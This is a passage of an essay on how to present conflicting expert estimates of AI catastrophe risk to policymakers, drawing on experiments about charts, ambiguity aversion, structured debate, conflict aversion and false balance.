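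The evidence for the dots is fairly thin. The effect shrinks to 0.12 or 0.13 when calculated from the policymakers' raw answers, and it isn't statistically significant on other measures, including the overall distance from the models. It also didn't appear for warming above 4°C, the most dangerous band. Bosetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 business students (140 in the paper's introduction) who had prepared for a mock negotiation. The students moved further towards the models than the policymakers had, but the choice of chart had no effect on them. These figures come from the preprint, and the journal added a correction to the published article in April 2017.

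Bosetti and colleagues treated the projections as the answer that a non-specialist should accept, which is reasonable for a set of established climate models. AI has no equivalent set of models, and the minister's problem is that two groups of specialists recommend different answers. A chart could also bring a reader closer to a group's average without teaching the reader what its members assume or why they differ.

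An incidental result was that only 18% of the policymakers gave four probabilities that added up to 100%. This may be partly because the form asked them to mark a separate scale for each band. Even so, an adviser who gives a minister a table of probabilities shouldn't expect the minister to multiply five conditional probabilities, and should print the product and each premise's share of the gap.

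### Betting on experts who disagree

In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* (2020), Berger and Bosetti report a betting game that 80 policymakers from 49 countries played at the same summit. Players chose between two urns and guessed the colour of a ball drawn from the one they picked. A correct guess was worth €50, but the researchers paid only one player in 50, chosen at random. One urn always held 50 red and 50 black balls. The table shows how many policymakers, and how many students in a later laboratory version, preferred that urn to each of three others.

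| Alternative to the urn with known contents | Policymakers who preferred the known urn | Students who preferred the known urn |
|---|---|---|
| 100 balls in unknown proportions | 57.5% | 70% |
| Two experts disagree: one says all red, the other all black | 51% | 62% |
| A coin toss decides whether all the balls are red or all are black | 30% | 17% |

The instructions described the two experts as experienced, with excellent track records. A player who trusts them equally has a 50% chance of winning, the same as with the known urn. A player who trusts one slightly more can do better by betting on that expert's colour. For example, someone who thinks the first expert is 60% likely to be right has a 60% chance of winning. The disputed urn is therefore never the worse bet, yet half of the policymakers avoided it.

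Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion. Poor arithmetic doesn't fully explain it. Of the 41 policymakers who correctly treated the coin-toss urn as equal to the known one, 22 still preferred the known urn to the one with unknown proportions. Berger and Bosetti argue that such people may treat odds differently when nobody can establish them objectively, and that this needn't be irrational.

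An adviser can't predict from a minister's aversion to ambiguity whether the minister will favour restricting AI. Berger and Bosetti point out that ambiguity aversion favours stricter climate policy because the uncertainty is about the harm from emissions. In the AI debate, experts also disagree about whether restrictions would work, and that disagreement could lead a minister who dislikes unknown odds to reject an expensive rule.

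The way the estimates are displayed could still affect the decision. Suppose a minister sees separate estimates of 0.12% and 20% and, out of caution, gives the higher one twice the weight. The combined risk is then about 13.4%, compared with 10.1% under equal weights. A measure worth taking only if the risk exceeds 12% would be rejected if the minister saw only the equal-weight average, but approved if the minister saw both estimates. A cautious minister may be entitled to weight the estimates this way, but officials should know that the layout of the briefing could have led to that choice.

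### Making a group argue both sides

Neither Paris experiment tested whether conflicting advice helps people examine assumptions. Management researchers have studied this since 1969, when Richard Mason published a study of dialectical inquiry. In this method, part of a group writes a plan and lists the assumptions behind it, and the rest write a counterplan based on opposite assumptions. The two sides then debate which assumptions to keep. In devil's advocacy, the second side only criticises the plan. A consensus group has no assigned sides and talks until everyone accepts a recommendation.

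Burnham's cabinet committee on AI could try dialectical inquiry fairly easily. One team of officials might propose licensing for advanced AI systems, assuming that dangerous behaviour will escape monitoring. A second team would then design the best policy it could, assuming that monitoring works. The teams would have to debate whether monitoring works, the premise that accounted for most of the gap between the two camps in the illustrative table.

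In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared the three methods in groups of MBA students analysing a business case. Judges rated the groups' recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy each produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to work together again.

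In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) later tested the methods on middle managers who were involved in strategic planning and rising quickly in their companies. The groups that argued again made better decisions. Their members also reported rethinking their own assumptions more, but accepted the decisions less. With practice, all the groups made better decisions in less time, and their members reacted more favourably. People may therefore dislike structured argument partly because they are new to it, so a committee that meets every month may come to like it more.

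Argument seems to help groups by drawing out what individual members know. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) found that groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, while consensus groups did not. A committee that aims for agreement from the start may therefore benefit little from having several members.

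Results from other studies conflict on which kind of argument works best. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* reports a laboratory experiment in which groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions and chose a better one than groups using dialectical inquiry. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments with a business simulation, one with students and one with experienced managers. Dialectical inquiry left the simulated companies in a better long-term position than the other two methods tested, and participants were more satisfied with it, contrary to the earlier results.

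Charles Schwenk's 1989 meta-analysis of past experiments found neither devil's advocacy nor dialectical inquiry superior to the other. His 1990 meta-analysis, as De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise it, found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't. These results support organised criticism more strongly than any particular form of it. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies and found that laboratory experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while case studies in real organisations supported dialectical inquiry.

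Part of the explanation may be whether people take part in the argument or only read it. In a 1980 experiment, Schwenk and Richard Cosier asked 96 business undergraduates to predict a company's price-earnings ratio from three financial indicators. Some received an expert's plan, some a plan and a counterplan, and others a plan and a critique. The researchers suggested that a critique encourages readers to examine the plan's assumptions, whereas a counterplan encourages them to pick one of the two plans. If they were right, a table with a column for each AI camp could likewise encourage readers to pick a column instead of examining the camps' assumptions. An adviser could test a version in which each camp also criticises the other's premises.

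De Dreu and Weingart cite experiments in which teams made better decisions if their members disagreed before the discussion, but warn that this benefit breaks down quickly as conflict intensifies. An Oxford University Press blog post on management research (2020) recommends causal maps, which show how a group thinks one thing leads to another, to keep people arguing about ideas instead of each other. The argument maps drawn for AI risk could serve the same purpose in a meeting, even if they are too large for a briefing.

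These experiments come closest to measuring whether disagreement helps people find assumptions. But the judges were rating assumptions about a business case, and a premise they rated highly isn't necessarily true or important. A minister needs to know which premise contributes most to the gap between two forecasts, which is a narrower question than whether a group's assumptions are good.

### Why people prefer vague agreement

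Disagreement among experts may make outside readers suspicious. Smithson (1999), in *Conflict aversion*, compared two ways of conveying the same information, in which two equally believable sources either contradict each other or agree on a vague message. For example, one adviser might put a risk at 5% and another at 15%, or both might say it is between 5% and 15%. Across three studies, people generally preferred the vague agreement and considered the conflicting sources less credible.

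Smithson offers two explanations. Disagreement makes people doubt that the sources are competent. It also forces them to disagree with at least one source, whereas they can accept a vague joint statement without contradicting anybody. Readers' preference for vague wording may help explain why "uncertain likelihood" survives so many rounds of review in an international report, even though the phrase hides the contested assumption.

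People strongly avoided conflicting sources when the outcome was good but were almost evenly split when it was bad, and they preferred conflicting sources for some combinations of outcome and probability. AI catastrophe is a bad outcome, so ministers may dislike conflicting estimates of it less than the headline result suggests. But the damage to credibility was the same for good and bad outcomes, so reframing a briefing probably won't remove it.

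Insurance professionals react similarly when they set prices. Cabantous (2007), in *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, surveyed 78 French actuaries, who charged more to cover a risk when its probability was uncertain, and more again when the uncertainty came from disagreement rather than an imprecise forecast. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2012), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, found the same among American insurers pricing flood and hurricane cover, but the difference was smaller for fire. Perhaps insurers know fires well enough to rely less on outside experts. If so, conflicting advice would influence AI policy more, because ministers have little experience of their own with AI.

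Suppose a building is worth $100,000, and one adviser puts the yearly chance of its destruction at 1% while another puts it at 3%. If the two estimates get equal weight, the expected loss is $2,000. An insurer might charge $2,000 when both advisers give the same range of 1% to 3%, but $2,400 when one says 1% and the other says 3%. In the second case, the insurer is acting as if the chance were 2.4%, which amounts to giving the higher estimate 70% of the weight.

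How people respond to disagreement also depends on whether they see it alone or beside an alternative. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, participants chose between a small certain payment and a larger uncertain one. They treated two conflicting estimates of the chance of winning, 25% and 75%, the same as an agreed range of 25% to 75%. When they chose directly between a lottery with conflicting estimates and an equally good one with an agreed range, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting estimates. *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions* (Dan, Sanghvi and Levy, 2023) describes the design of what appears to be the same research. In the choices against a certain $5, the lotteries paid up to $120 and the conflicting estimates were equally far above and below 50%. A direct choice could offer one lottery with conflicting estimates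 of 5% and 25% and another with an agreed range of 5% to 25%.

The same pattern may explain why Berger and Bosetti's policymakers were no more averse to the urn with disagreeing experts than to the urn with unknown proportions. They compared each of these urns with one whose proportions were known, but did not compare the two directly. Governments, however, have to compare risks when they divide a budget among them. If a briefing gives an agreed range for pandemics and two opposing figures for AI, officials may favour the pandemic budget because its experts seem more reliable. An adviser should use the same format for both risks, either showing individual experts' estimates or giving ranges on the first page followed by the individual estimates.

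Showing differences doesn't always reduce trust. In the Paris chart experiment, policymakers gave the version with every model an average of 4.8 out of 7 for credibility, and the version with only a range 4.6. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the experiment showed no sign of the loss of trust that Smithson found. Perhaps readers see 30 dots on a chart as normal scientific variation, but see two experts who contradict each other as quarrelling. Including each expert's reasons might also help, because readers could see that two competent people started from different premises. Smithson compared forms of message but didn't test the effect of including reasons, so this remains a guess.

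### Wishful reading and false balance

A range avoids making experts look as if they are quarrelling, but readers can interpret it more freely. Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues found in 2017 that people tend to read a range in the direction they prefer. Given only "0.12% to 20%", a minister who dislikes regulation might settle on a figure near the bottom, and one who wants a ban on a figure near the top. Marking each expert's estimate inside the range should make this harder, since readers can see where the estimates cluster. The Paris results are consistent with that idea, but Bosetti and colleagues measured movement towards the models, not wishful reading.

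Derek Koehler found in 2016 that quoting one expert from each side can make a lopsided split look more balanced, even when readers can also see how many experts hold each view. Critics of journalism call this distortion false balance. A headcount is still worth printing beside the quotations, but it may not be enough to correct the distortion.

Quoting only Yampolskiy and LeCun would mislead readers in the same way as a table with one row for each. It would also leave out the many researchers between the extremes, including those near the 5% median of the 2023 AI Impacts survey. An adviser could reduce the distortion by also quoting someone near the median, or by choosing five or six quotations roughly in proportion to the survey responses.

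### How far the results apply to AI policy

Students seem to be a poor guide to how officials respond to charts. The chart with every model influenced policymakers in Paris but not the business students, who had studied the subject and began with similar expectations. Students are a better guide to broad attitudes, such as what officials dislike. In Berger and Bosetti's game, policymakers and students both tended to avoid unknown odds and disagreeing experts, although the students did so more often.

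Climate negotiators more closely resemble the people who will decide AI policy, but the advice they saw differed from AI risk forecasts. The climate models came from an established field and all projected the same quantity, and nobody had to choose between two schools of thought. The AI camps' final estimates were more than 160 times apart, and their members are public figures with reputations to defend. Readers who recognised the names might still see a quarrel in a chart with one dot for each expert. Negotiators also had national positions to protect, and ministers in countries with large AI companies may have similar reasons to resist the evidence.

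The management experiments apply better to a committee that spends hours arguing over a decision than to a minister who reads a four-page briefing. Many of the participants were students, the business cases were simpler than AI policy, and most groups broke up when the experiment ended. In a real government, people who lose an argument still have to carry out the decision, so low acceptance of it could do more damage than it did in the laboratory.

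Researchers could test this directly with forecasts of AI risk. They would randomly give officials one of four briefings on the same expert forecasts: a pooled figure, a range, a chart with a mark for each expert, or a table of premises with reasons. They would then ask the officials which premise accounts for most of the gap between the camps and what evidence would change each camp's estimate. To test whether the officials could use the answers, the researchers could also ask them to decide on a cheap measure that both camps support and an expensive one that the camps disagree about.

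The main difficulty would be finding enough officials. Suppose half of those who read the pooled figure named the main premise correctly by guessing, and a better briefing raised the share who named it correctly to 66%, a gain like the one in Paris. Researchers would need roughly 150 people for each briefing, or about 600 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5% significance level. Bosetti and colleagues had about 70 per chart, although each person gave four answers. A group of governments could probably recruit 600 officials between them, and researchers should measure how much the officials trusted the experts as well as what they understood.
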